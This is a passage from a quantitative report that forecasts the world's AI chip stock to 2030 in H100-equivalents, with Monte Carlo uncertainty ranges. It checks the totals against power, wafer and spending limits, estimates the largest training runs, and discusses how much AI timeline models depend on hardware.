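The first 1.2 matches the 15–20% margin on the 2025 stock. The second is close to the yearly growth errors of Dean's forecast (2.6 ÷ 2.25) and the Nvidia trend (2.8 ÷ 2.3). Under the rule, a forecast can be off in either direction by a factor of 1.4 after one year, 1.7 after two and 2.5 after four. Eight of the ten scores fall within this range and the other two are just outside, so it is roughly an 80% range.

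The rule assumes that a growth rate that is too low in one year stays too low. If each year's error were independent, the errors would partly offset, and the factor after four years would be only about 1.5. The wider range is safer because Dean's growth rate was too low in both 2025 and 2026.

The ten scores are closer to three independent tests, because their periods overlap and every outcome depends on Epoch AI's estimates. A forecast range that contained the outcome only half the time would still pass all three tests one time in eight.

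None of the scores covers a forecast more than three years ahead, so the four-year factor is an extrapolation. One longer-range case is encouraging. A retrospective quoted in the comments on the AI Futures Project's grading judged that Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasts of spending and FLOP per dollar were "pretty close", although Cotra badly underestimated algorithmic progress. But AI investment has not collapsed since 2020, and TSMC has had no long stoppage. Past errors therefore can't be used to estimate how large a miss either event would cause, so a forecaster who thinks one could happen before 2030 has reason to model it as a separate case.

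## A worked projection to 2030 with uncertainty

By the end of 2030, the world will probably have about 650 million H100e of working AI chips, more than 12 times the total at the end of 2026. A reasonable 80% range is 340 million to 1 billion. The central figure is about 430 million when counted in BF16.

### 2027 and 2028, from announced products

The projection starts from the 20 million H100e that vendors had sold by the end of 2025 and repeats one step each year:

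**Stock at year end = 0.95 × last year's stock + this year's sales**

The 0.95 allows for 5% of chips failing or being retired each year. With sales of 33 million H100e in 2026 and 75 million in 2027, the stock is 52 million at the end of 2026 and 124 million a year later.

For 2028, the forecaster can still multiply packages by throughput, because most of the chips that will ship that year already have names.

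| 2028 shipments | Packages, millions | H100e per package | H100e, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 7.2 | 11 | 79 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1.8 | 8.8 | 16 |
| Google TPU 8t | 7.2 | 3.2 | 23 |
| AMD MI455X | 0.7 | 10.1 | 7 |
| Amazon Trainium3 and Trainium4 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 10 |
| Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI chips | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | | 140 |

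Nvidia's output rises from 2.0 million packages a quarter in late 2027 to 2.5 million a year later. Rubin Ultra starts one quarter late, the median delay for a new chip in an existing rack, and then follows the usual ramp curve. Vendors other than Nvidia and Huawei ship 40% more packages than the midpoints of their 2027 ranges, in line with the assumed growth in memory supply. AMD hasn't published the throughput of its MI500 series, so the projection uses the MI455X's throughput instead.

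The table includes no Feynman chips. Nvidia has announced Feynman for 2028, but the chip needs a new rack, and the suggested median delay for a new rack is three quarters. If Nvidia means the second half of the year, as it did with Rubin and Rubin Ultra, volume shipments would start in spring 2029.

These shipments need about 5.7 billion gigabytes of HBM if each Rubin Ultra has 341 GB, and 6.9 billion if each has 512 GB. If supply grows 40% a year, about 6.1 billion gigabytes would be usable in 2028, which is enough only for the 341 GB version. With 512 GB, Nvidia would have to ship about 1.6 million fewer Rubin Ultras, which would cut the total by up to 17 million H100e.

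In BF16, the same shipments come to 89 million H100e, because Nvidia's newer chips count for less than half as much in that format. This assumes that other vendors' chips run BF16 at half their FP8 speed, as the H100 does.

### A rule for 2029 and 2030

From 2029 the projection needs a rule for how fast sales grow. A simple one closes half the gap to a long-run growth rate, *L*, each year:

**Growth this year = L + ½ × (last year's growth − L)**

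Dean's growth rates for the years after 2027, when limited wafer supply slows chip production, imply an *L* of about 1.7. Sales in the table above grow 1.87-fold in 2028, so the rule gives 1.78-fold growth in 2029 and 1.74-fold growth in 2030. Vendors would sell 250 million H100e in 2029 and 435 million in 2030, bringing the stock to about 905 million.

Extending the current trend gives a much larger number. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) thinks forecasters can probably carry current trends forward to 2030 "without too much doubt". But at the 3.3-fold annual growth Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, 15 million H100e at the end of 2025 would become 5.9 billion by the end of 2030.

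### Testing the totals against limits

To check these totals, a forecaster needs to know how much power and money each new H100e requires. The figures below are averages over all vendors and include the data center building.

| New chips | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility kilowatts per H100e | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Dollars per H100e | 18,000 | 16,000 | 12,300 | 9,500 |

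The 2027 values for compute per dollar and per watt are close to Rubin's, adjusted for the remaining Blackwells and other vendors' chips. They improve slowly in 2028 because Rubin Ultra may be no better than Rubin on either measure. After that, both improve 30% a year, which Epoch AI gives as the historical rate for compute per dollar.

The next table shows what three growth paths would require in 2030. The power figure for 3.3-fold growth uses Rubin's best case, 0.28 kilowatts per H100e, for every chip in the stock.

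| Path | Stock at end of 2030, millions | Power, gigawatts | Spending in 2030, trillions | Wafers in 2030, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock grows 3.3-fold a year | 5,900 | 1,640 | $39 | 18 |
| Sales grow 2.5-fold a year | 2,100 | 760 | $12 | 5.7 |
| Growth slows towards 1.7-fold | 905 | 370 | $4.1 | 1.9 |

Power supply rules out 3.3-fold growth. The chips would need 1,640 gigawatts, or nearly 2,200 if the projection starts from the newer count of 20 million H100e. All the power stations in the United States have a combined capacity of about 1,280 gigawatts, according to Dean.

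**Wafer** supply also rules out the 3.3-fold path. The 2028 shipments average about 125 H100e per leading-edge wafer. If that improves 1.35-fold a year, the 3.3-fold path needs 18 million wafers in 2030 and the slowest path needs 1.9 million. TSMC was shipping 3-nanometre wafers at a rate of 1.6 million a year in late 2025. If it expands capacity by 15% a year, the rate Dean gives, it could make about 3 million in 2030, and the slowest path would take more than 60% of them. AI now accounts for about a third of the company's revenue, according to *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Morgan, 2026). TSMC may expand faster than 15% a year. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that it planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026.

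The supply of lithography machines sets a more distant limit. The *Compute Forecast* for the Europe 2031 scenario (2026) projects that about 700 extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, will be in use by 2031. It estimates that they could in theory produce 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute from 2026 onwards. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, AI chips would therefore take up nearly all of the machines, leaving almost none for phones and PCs.

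Money looks like the tightest limit on the slowest path. Epoch AI estimates that spending of $1 trillion a year is almost 1% of world output, so $4.1 trillion would be about 3% of output in 2030. The largest cloud companies can't fund that from their current businesses. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in that year's third quarter. Further growth depends on borrowing, outside investors or much higher AI revenue.

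### The revised central case

Two changes, both judgements about how much investors will fund, bring the central case within a more plausible budget. First, spending grows by about 50% in 2028, to $2 trillion, instead of by the recent 70%. This buys 125 million H100e instead of 140 million. Second, the long-run annual growth factor falls from 1.7 to 1.3, which matches constant spending on chips that improve 30% a year.

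| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in sales | 2.4 | 2.27 | 1.67 | 1.48 | 1.39 |
| Sales, million H100e (FP8) | 33 | 75 | 125 | 185 | 258 |
| Stock, million H100e (FP8) | 52 | 124 | 243 | 416 | 654 |
| Sales, million H100e (BF16) | 30 | 50 | 79 | 117 | 163 |
| Stock, million H100e (BF16) | 49 | 96 | 171 | 279 | 428 |
| Spending, trillions | $0.8 | $1.35 | $2.0 | $2.3 | $2.5 |
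| Power for the stock, gigawatts | 64 | 105 | 163 | 225 | 291 |

The BF16 rows for 2029 and 2030 assume that new chips keep the 2028 ratio between the two formats. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 585 million of the 654 million H100e would be running at the end of 2030.

The long-run rate, *L*, has a limited effect on the 2030 stock because the rule applies for only two years. Setting *L* to 1.45, close to the recent trend in compute per dollar, raises the stock by 7%, while setting it to 1.0 lowers the stock by 12%.

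A shortage of power could still make this case fail. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. At that share, the country would have 117 of the 163 gigawatts in 2028, and its sites would draw about 94 gigawatts on average if they ran at 80% of capacity. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a projection by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that all US data centres will use 6.7–12% of the country's electricity by 2028. The top of that range is an average of roughly 60 gigawatts. The laboratory published its projection in December 2024, before much of the current boom, but utilities that planned around it would have built too little for this case.

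### Simulating the uncertainty

A range for 2030 has to combine uncertainty about several inputs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does this for individual developers with Monte Carlo simulation, and the projection below uses the same method for world compute. Here `lognormal(a, b)` means a random value with median *a* whose natural logarithm has standard deviation *b*.

```
central sales, million H100e, 2027 to 2030:
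    nvidia = 52, 85, 126, 176
    others = 23, 40, 59, 82
most that $4 trillion can buy:
    limit = 222, 250, 325, 421

repeat 100,000 times:
    count   = lognormal(1, 0.11)    # error in today's count
    shared  = lognormal(1, 0.12)    # factories all vendors use
    own_nv  = lognormal(1, 0.15)    # Nvidia's own volume
    own_oth = lognormal(1, 0.20)    # other vendors' own volume
    grow    = lognormal(1, 0.25)    # yearly volume growth
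    chip    = lognormal(1, 0.06)    # throughput in 2027
    improve = lognormal(1, 0.10)    # yearly throughput growth
    loss    = lognormal(0.05, 0.50) # share of chips lost a year
    ultra   = lognormal(1, 0.86)    # Rubin Ultra, quarters late
    feynman = lognormal(3, 0.86)    # Feynman, quarters late

    stock = 52 × count
    for year = 2027 to 2030:
        k = year − 2027
        late = delay_effect(year, ultra, feynman)
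        sales = own_nv × nvidia[year] × late
              + own_oth × others[year]
        sales = sales × count × shared × chip × (grow × improve)^k
        sales = min(sales, limit[year])
        stock = stock × (1 − loss) + sales
        save stock for this year

for each year, report the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles
```

The function `delay_effect` divides Nvidia's average compute per package under the drawn delays by the average under the median delays, using the ramp curve for both. Lognormal distributions suit these inputs because the inputs can't be negative and an estimate is as likely to be twice the true value as half of it.

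The standard deviations are mostly judgements. The 0.11 for today's count corresponds to a 90% range of plus or minus 20%. The 0.25 for volume growth allows sales growth in 2030 to range from almost zero to about 1.9-fold.

### Which errors move together

Vendors that share factories tend to have good and bad years together. Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026) reports that demand for advanced manufacturing and packaging still exceeds supply. Memory supply is also tight. According to 凤凰网's *刷新历史纪录！全球芯片Q3销售额破3.47万亿元* (2026), SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for 2026, and some customers were already securing supplies for 2027 and 2028. If TSMC or the memory makers fall behind, nearly every vendor ships less, so the simulation multiplies all their sales by the same `shared` value.

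The shared factor widens the range only slightly, because Nvidia alone makes up about 70% of sales. With it, the 80% range for 2027 volume extends 1.24-fold either side of the centre, compared with 1.21-fold if the vendors' errors were independent and 1.30-fold if every vendor moved exactly together. Scarcity can also push vendors in opposite directions, since memory that Google doesn't get may go to Nvidia.

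Correlation between years has a bigger effect. The simulation draws `grow` once and applies it to every year, so a boom or slump continues to 2030. Without the spending limit, the 80% range for the 2030 stock is about a factor of two either side of the centre. Drawing a new value each year would shrink that factor to 1.7, but errors in past growth forecasts have tended to persist.

The simulation does not include a long stoppage at TSMC. If almost all 2029 sales disappeared and 2030 then went as planned, the stock would end up at about 480 million H100e. The effects of a war or an earthquake could easily last longer, so it is better to treat a stoppage as a separate scenario than to widen the lognormal inputs to cover it.

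### Why not multiply the worst cases

When a forecast multiplies independent inputs, the variances of their logarithms add. Suppose there are four inputs, and the 80% range for each extends 1.3-fold either side of its median. The standard deviation of the forecast's logarithm is then twice that of a single input's, so the low case should be a factor of 1.3², or 1.7, below the median. Multiplying the four pessimistic values would put it a factor of 1.3⁴, or 2.9, below, which is too low because independent inputs rarely all go wrong together.

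Setting every input in the 2030 projection to a pessimistic value, with a 10% chance of being that bad or worse, gives about 160 million H100e. The projection's 10th percentile is higher, at about 340 million, because the inputs are unlikely to all be that bad at once. For seven independent inputs, the chance is one in ten million.

### Which inputs matter most

A forecaster can find how much each input contributes to the uncertainty by moving it up and down by one standard deviation, averaging the sizes of the two changes in the logarithm of the stock, and squaring the result. The table gives each input's share of the sum of these squares, before the spending limit is applied. Volume in 2027 combines the shared factor with the vendors' own factors.

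| Input | Share of variance, 2027 | Share of variance, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Count of today's chips | 50% | 4% |
| Volume in 2027 | 43% | 8% |
| Growth in volume after 2027 | – | 73% |
| Throughput per package in 2027 | 5% | 1% |
| Growth in throughput after 2027 | – | 12% |
| Delays | 1% | 2% |
| Failures and retirement | under 1% | under 1% |

For 2027, the largest source of uncertainty is how many chips already exist, even though most of the 2027 stock hasn't shipped yet. Forecasters estimate both past and future Nvidia shipments by dividing revenue by price, so an error in that method shifts the whole total.

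By 2030, growth in the number of chips accounts for almost three-quarters of the variance. Throughput and delays together account for only about 15%. Knowing Feynman's exact specifications would narrow the 2030 range only slightly, much less than a reliable forecast of AI spending would.

### Low, central and high cases

The low and high cases are approximate 10th and 90th percentiles, calculated by adding the variances above and then applying the $4 trillion spending limit to the high case.

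| Stock at year end, million H100e | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, low | 45 | 100 | 180 | 260 | 340 |
| FP8, central | 52 | 124 | 243 | 416 | 654 |
| FP8, high | 60 | 150 | 330 | 640 | 1,000 |
| BF16, low | 43 | 80 | 130 | 180 | 230 |
| BF16, central | 49 | 96 | 171 | 279 | 428 |
| BF16, high | 57 | 120 | 230 | 420 | 670 |

In the low case, vendors sell roughly 90 million H100e a year from 2028 to 2030. The price per H100e keeps falling, so annual spending drops from about $1.4 trillion in 2028 to less than $1 trillion in 2030. This would be an investment slump, and factories would have spare capacity, but the stock of compute would still grow more than sevenfold in four years.

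Without a spending limit, the high case would reach about 1.4 billion H100e, but buyers would have to spend about $7 trillion in 2030. Limiting spending to $4 trillion a year reduces the high case to 1 billion H100e. Epoch AI argues that compute growth at the leading labs could continue at its recent pace only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. A forecaster who expects that acceleration before 2030 should remove the limit and use the higher figure.

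The high case needs about 435 gigawatts, which is also near the limit of what lithography allows. The Europe 2031 forecast estimates that half of all EUV capacity could make enough chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI compute between 2026 and 2031.

Judging by the errors in past forecasts, these ranges may be too narrow. The rule fitted to those errors gives an 80% range of a factor of 1.4 either way after one year and 2.5 after four, whereas the simulation gives a factor of 1.2 for 2027. Some of the difference is justified because Nvidia has already committed to buying most of what it needs for 2027, but the rest may be overconfidence. A cautious forecaster could use 85 to 180 million for 2027 and lower the 2030 low case to 260 million.

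### Other projections to 2030

The closest published comparisons are in gigawatts. The Europe 2031 forecast projects about 370 gigawatts of AI compute by 2031 and cites a 2025 AI Futures Project estimate of 435 gigawatts by 2030. The revised central case is 291 gigawatts. At that case's average of 0.44 kilowatts per H100e, the two published figures would equal roughly 830 million and 980 million H100e.

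The Europe 2031 forecast starts from 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 and slows growth from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold a year. Lowering that multiple by the same proportion each year gives 376 gigawatts after five years, almost exactly the published total, so "2031" seems to mean the start of that year. The table compares the implied growth in power with growth in the central case.

| Growth in power | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
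|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe 2031, implied | 2.2 | 1.91 | 1.66 | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| Revised central case | 2.1 | 1.66 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.29 |

Europe 2031 and the central case start at nearly the same level, and about half of the gap between them opens in 2027, when Europe 2031 implies about 60 gigawatts of new capacity, compared with 45 in the central case. Some of that difference may reflect less efficient chips rather than more compute, because less efficient chips use more power for the same compute. For example, Europe 2031 puts China's share of world compute at about 11% in gigawatts but only 5% in H100e.

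Growth also slows for different reasons in the two forecasts. Europe 2031 expects a shortage of lithography machines, while the central case here assumes that buyers become less willing to increase spending. Without the budget revision, growth slowing towards 1.7-fold gives about 370 gigawatts, the same as Europe 2031, so the forecasts differ mostly because of their assumptions about spending.

The AI Futures Project's forecast of 435 gigawatts by the end of 2030 starts lower than the central case and grows faster. Dean's 2025 forecast had 62 gigawatts at the end of 2027, compared with 105 in the central case, partly because it assumed only 550 watts per H100e. Growing from 62 to 435 gigawatts in three years requires 1.9-fold growth a year, compared with 1.4-fold in the central case. The 1.9-fold rate is hard to reconcile with Dean's expectation that chip volume would grow only 1.25-fold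 a year after 2027, unless each chip also used much more power.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) has the highest growth rate. Based on past growth in compute, it projects that the world's capacity to generate text on Blackwell chips will grow 3.4-fold a year through 2032. At that rate, the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would grow to 9 billion by the end of 2030. The article examines whether supply can keep up with demand for AI, which it estimates is growing about tenfold a year. A generous supply estimate makes its predicted shortage more convincing, but as a forecast of the 2030 stock, 3.4-fold growth fails the same checks on power, money and wafers as 3.3-fold growth.

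## From world compute to one developer's training run

The largest training run that starts at the end of 2026 will probably use about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, and the largest at the end of 2028 about 10^28. Either figure could be wrong by a factor of three or more, mostly because developers rarely disclose how much of their compute goes to one model. The calculation multiplies six quantities:

**Training FLOP = H100e running worldwide × developer's share × run's share × seconds × peak FLOP/s per H100e × utilisation**

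### How much one developer has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading labs had at the end of 2025, including what they rented. The last column shows each lab's median estimate as a share of the 12 to 16 million H100e then running worldwide.

| Lab | Million H100e | 90% range | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11–15% |
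| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4–5% |
| Total | 6.1 | – | 38–51% |

Together, the five therefore probably had less than half. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because Google and Meta also use AI chips for cloud customers, advertising and recommendations, and don't publish the full split.

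OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company expects its 2026 compute bill to reach $50 billion, about triple its 2025 total. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

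Spending growth overstates compute growth when rents are rising. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX agreed to rent Google 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 for $920 million a month. If they are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than three times the $1.30 that H100s cost in August 2025. Anthropic has rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100e, which raises Anthropic's share of world compute and lowers SpaceXAI's without changing the total.

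Power is a better guide. Third-party forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI's capacity at 5–6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, up from 1.9. The midpoint implies an extra 3.6 gigawatts. If these hold Blackwells, OpenAI will have about 6 million H100e, or 16% of the roughly 37 million running worldwide. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12, and each new gigawatt holds a mix of Blackwells and Rubins worth 2 million H100e, OpenAI would have 19 million at the end of 2027. That would be 19% of about 100 million, so its share would still be rising, but more slowly than in 2026.

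Newer contracts support further growth but don't determine its pace. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes one campus nearly as large as OpenAI's 2027 target. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports a smaller deal for 457 megawatts of AMD MI455X capacity over six years. At 4 kilowatts per GPU, that is about 1.2 million H100e. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) found that OpenAI raised its planned compute bill by more than 40% between February and July. A share of 20% at the end of 2028 seems a reasonable central guess, with a range of 12–33%.

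### How much goes to one run

Only a minority of a developer's compute goes into the models it releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

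These are shares of a year's spending, but the formula uses the share of the company's chips that the run occupies while it is under way. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users, so 10% of R&D compute is 5% of the year's total. A 100-day run that used all of that 5% would occupy 18% of the company's average fleet. A fleet that quadruples in a year averages only 54% of its year-end size, so the run would occupy about 10% of the year-end fleet.

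Developers appear to put very different shares of their compute into a single training run. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed run of 2025, on 32,000 H100s, about 13% of the compute Epoch AI estimates its frontier lab had at the end of 2024. xAI used around 100,000 H100s for Grok 3, about half of its compute at that date. A developer with few users can put more of its chips into one run, which may be why xAI trained Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate, despite ranking fifth in the table.

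### The product for 2026 and 2028

The table uses the end-of-year stock and the H100's FP8 peak of 1.979 PFLOP/s. Brackets show an 80% range for each input, based on judgement. The last row combines these ranges by treating the inputs as independent and adding the variances of their logarithms.

| | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| World compute running, million H100e | 37 (31–44) | 205 (150–275) |
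| Largest developer's share | 16% (12–21%) | 20% (12–33%) |
| Share of its chips on one run | 10% (4–25%) | 10% (4–25%) |
| Length, days | 100 (60–170) | 100 (60–170) |
| Utilisation of FP8 peak | 20% (15–26%) | 15% (10–22%) |
| Training run, FLOP | 2 × 10^27 (6 × 10^26 – 6 × 10^27) | 1 × 10^28 (3 × 10^27 – 4 × 10^28) |

For 2026, 37 million × 16% × 10% gives about 590,000 H100e. Each delivers 0.4 PFLOP/s for 8.6 million seconds (about 100 days). Utilisation is lower in 2028 because more of the chips will be Rubins.

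The run's share of chips accounts for about half of the variance for 2028, while the world's stock accounts for only 6%. Even a perfect forecast of installed compute would therefore hardly narrow the range for the largest run.

Outside estimates fall within these ranges. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* puts large pretraining runs at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 and 2 × 10^28 in 2028. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, could pretrain a model with 4 × 10^27 FLOP, twice the central figure here, because it assumes one run uses the whole site. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected one Microsoft site to complete over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP each, that would be 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

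The chips also have to be located where they can work together. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach about 1 million H100e by November, so the 2026 run fits on one site. The 2028 run needs about 4.1 million H100e, more than any site on Epoch AI's list for the start of that year. The largest is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million, and the largest listed for OpenAI has 2 million. OpenAI would have to expand a site beyond those plans or spread the run over several sites.

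### What installed compute says about model size

A developer can have far more compute and still train a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this. Until then, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, had used about 100 times as much compute as all later training. Around September 2024, developers found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, could match earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. OpenAI applied it to a smaller model. OpenAI's R&D budget still rose that year from about $5 billion to $9 billion, and more of the money went to experiments.

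Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, developers can't keep scaling it up without increasing total training compute again.

The split also changes how many FLOP the same chips deliver, because reinforcement learning has lower utilisation than pretraining. If half of a run's chip time delivers 20% of peak and the other half 5%, the average is 12.5%, and the 2026 run falls from 2 × 10^27 to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Developers also need the same chips to serve users. OpenAI and Anthropic raised their combined annualised revenue from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). If demand keeps growing faster than their fleets, the two companies may have to divert chips from training.

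Parameter counts are even harder to predict. If a developer increases parameters and training text in the same proportion, each grows with the square root of compute, so 15 times the compute gives about four times the parameters. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* instead projects that models will grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2028 on 15 times the compute. It also predicts that they will use a much smaller fraction of their parameters for each token and run short of text. A forecast of installed compute can rule out some very large runs, but it doesn't determine the size of the model.

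### The trend, and how long a rising share can sustain it

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), and that the largest known run, Grok 4, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run kept growing at that rate from Grok 4's release in 2025, it would use 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026, close to the estimate above, and 6 × 10^28 in 2028, above the top of the range. To reach the 2028 figure in 100 days, the largest developer would need to put about 60% of its chips into one run.

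The calculated supply grows only 2.3-fold a year from 2026 to 2028, compared with fivefold growth in training compute. Longer training runs explain part of the difference. They have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, which thinks this could end after 2027. Developers can't lengthen runs indefinitely, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms may finish first. Without the third that comes from longer runs, measured in logarithms, fivefold growth falls to 2.9-fold.

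Developers can also outgrow the world by taking a larger share of its compute:

**Share after *n* years = share today × (developer's growth ÷ world's growth)^n**

If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.6-fold, its share of the world total grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year. Starting from 12%, that share reaches half after ln(50 ÷ 12) ÷ ln(1.5) ≈ 3.5 years, which for OpenAI would be mid-2029. OpenAI and Anthropic together had up to 20% at the end of 2025, and they can't both grow at this rate for long because they would need every working AI chip in the world within four years.

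Once a developer's share of world compute stops rising, its compute grows only as fast as the world's, which in the central projection is about 1.6-fold in 2030. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to grow fourfold a year would then require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The developer could still move chips from other work into its largest training run, but that gain is also limited. If it had half the world's compute and put half of that into one run, the run would get 25% of world compute instead of the 2% assumed for 2028. That 12.5-fold gain would sustain fivefold annual growth for only about two and a half years if world compute were growing 1.7-fold a year.

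### Do lead times slow the growth sooner?

Edelman and Ho's argument for a slowdown, which Epoch AI published in 2025, rests on an estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and deploying it.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
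| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

If investors fund one tenfold step and wait to see what the resulting model earns before funding the next, each step takes longer than the last. On past trends OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho's adjustment for this delay moves that to about 2035. They apply the argument to a developer's total compute, and say training runs could keep growing fivefold for another year or two as developers give them a larger share of their chips.

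The main question is whether investors wait for revenue to grow before they finance compute, and recent evidence suggests that many don't. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres, much of it arranged before the company's revenue jumped in 2026. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Edelman and Ho wrote, and its growth has since accelerated to threefold a year.

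Lead times can also shrink. Edelman and Ho note that xAI built Colossus in 122 days, and they think the delay per tenfold step could be half their estimate. They cited 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Hyperion, which Epoch AI now expects to hold the world record at the start of 2028.

Plans for the largest sites nevertheless show some slowing. If the single-site record rose from 1.1 million H100e in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, it would be doubling every ten months instead of every seven, although developers may still announce sites that open before then. The 2028 estimate above already assumes slower spending growth, so also subtracting a lead-time delay would probably count some of the same slowdown twice.

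## How much AI timeline models depend on hardware progress

If chips improved only half as fast as they have been, a simple timeline model would put the arrival of advanced AI about three to six months later. Most such models estimate when a developer will reach a required level of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Roughly,

**Years to arrival = gap ÷ (spending growth + hardware growth + software growth)**

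Suppose effective compute has to rise a thousandfold, which is a gap of 3 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Suppose also that each year spending grows by 0.35 orders of magnitude (2.2-fold), FLOP per dollar by 0.15 (1.4-fold, close to Epoch AI's trend) and software efficiency by 0.5 (3.2-fold). Together these add 1 order of magnitude a year, so effective compute reaches the required level in 3 years.

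Halving hardware progress lowers the total to 0.925, and arrival takes 3.24 years, about three months longer. This assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate regardless of chip progress, but researchers need chips to test their ideas. If software progress slows in proportion to compute growth, both fall from 0.5 to 0.425. The total then falls to 0.85, and arrival takes 3.53 years, about six months longer than with no hardware slowdown.

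Forecasters don't know which version is closer to the truth. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured software gain may come from a few changes that help more at larger training scales. If so, developers with fewer chips would gain less from the same algorithms. Epoch AI also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

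### From brain comparisons to economic models

The earliest AI timeline forecasts relied almost entirely on hardware progress. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations a human brain performs per second and predicted when computers would match it. In 1988, Moravec predicted 2010, and he revised this to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted the late 2020s.

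In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system like the brain. Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double about every 2.5 years, that spending would double every two years until it reached a cap tied to GDP, and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. The median forecast was about 2050. At those rates, hardware provides nearly a third of the growth in effective compute, so halving the rate of hardware progress would add more than five years to a 30-year forecast. The effect would be larger once spending reached its cap.

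Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model treats hardware progress as partly a result of AI. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks, and as AI takes over more of them, both kinds of research speed up. Davidson's original inputs gave a date of 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and updated inputs give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This shift of about a decade shows how sensitive the model is to its inputs, but not how much of the change came from chips rather than spending or algorithms.

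Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, estimates how much training a model would need before people could no longer tell its writing from a human's. Like Cotra's report, it uses an outside projection of FLOP per dollar. GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, is closer to Davidson's model but adds an economy in which investors decide how much to spend on chips and research, so a hardware slowdown can also change spending. GATE's median settings put AGI in 2034.

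### The AI Futures Model

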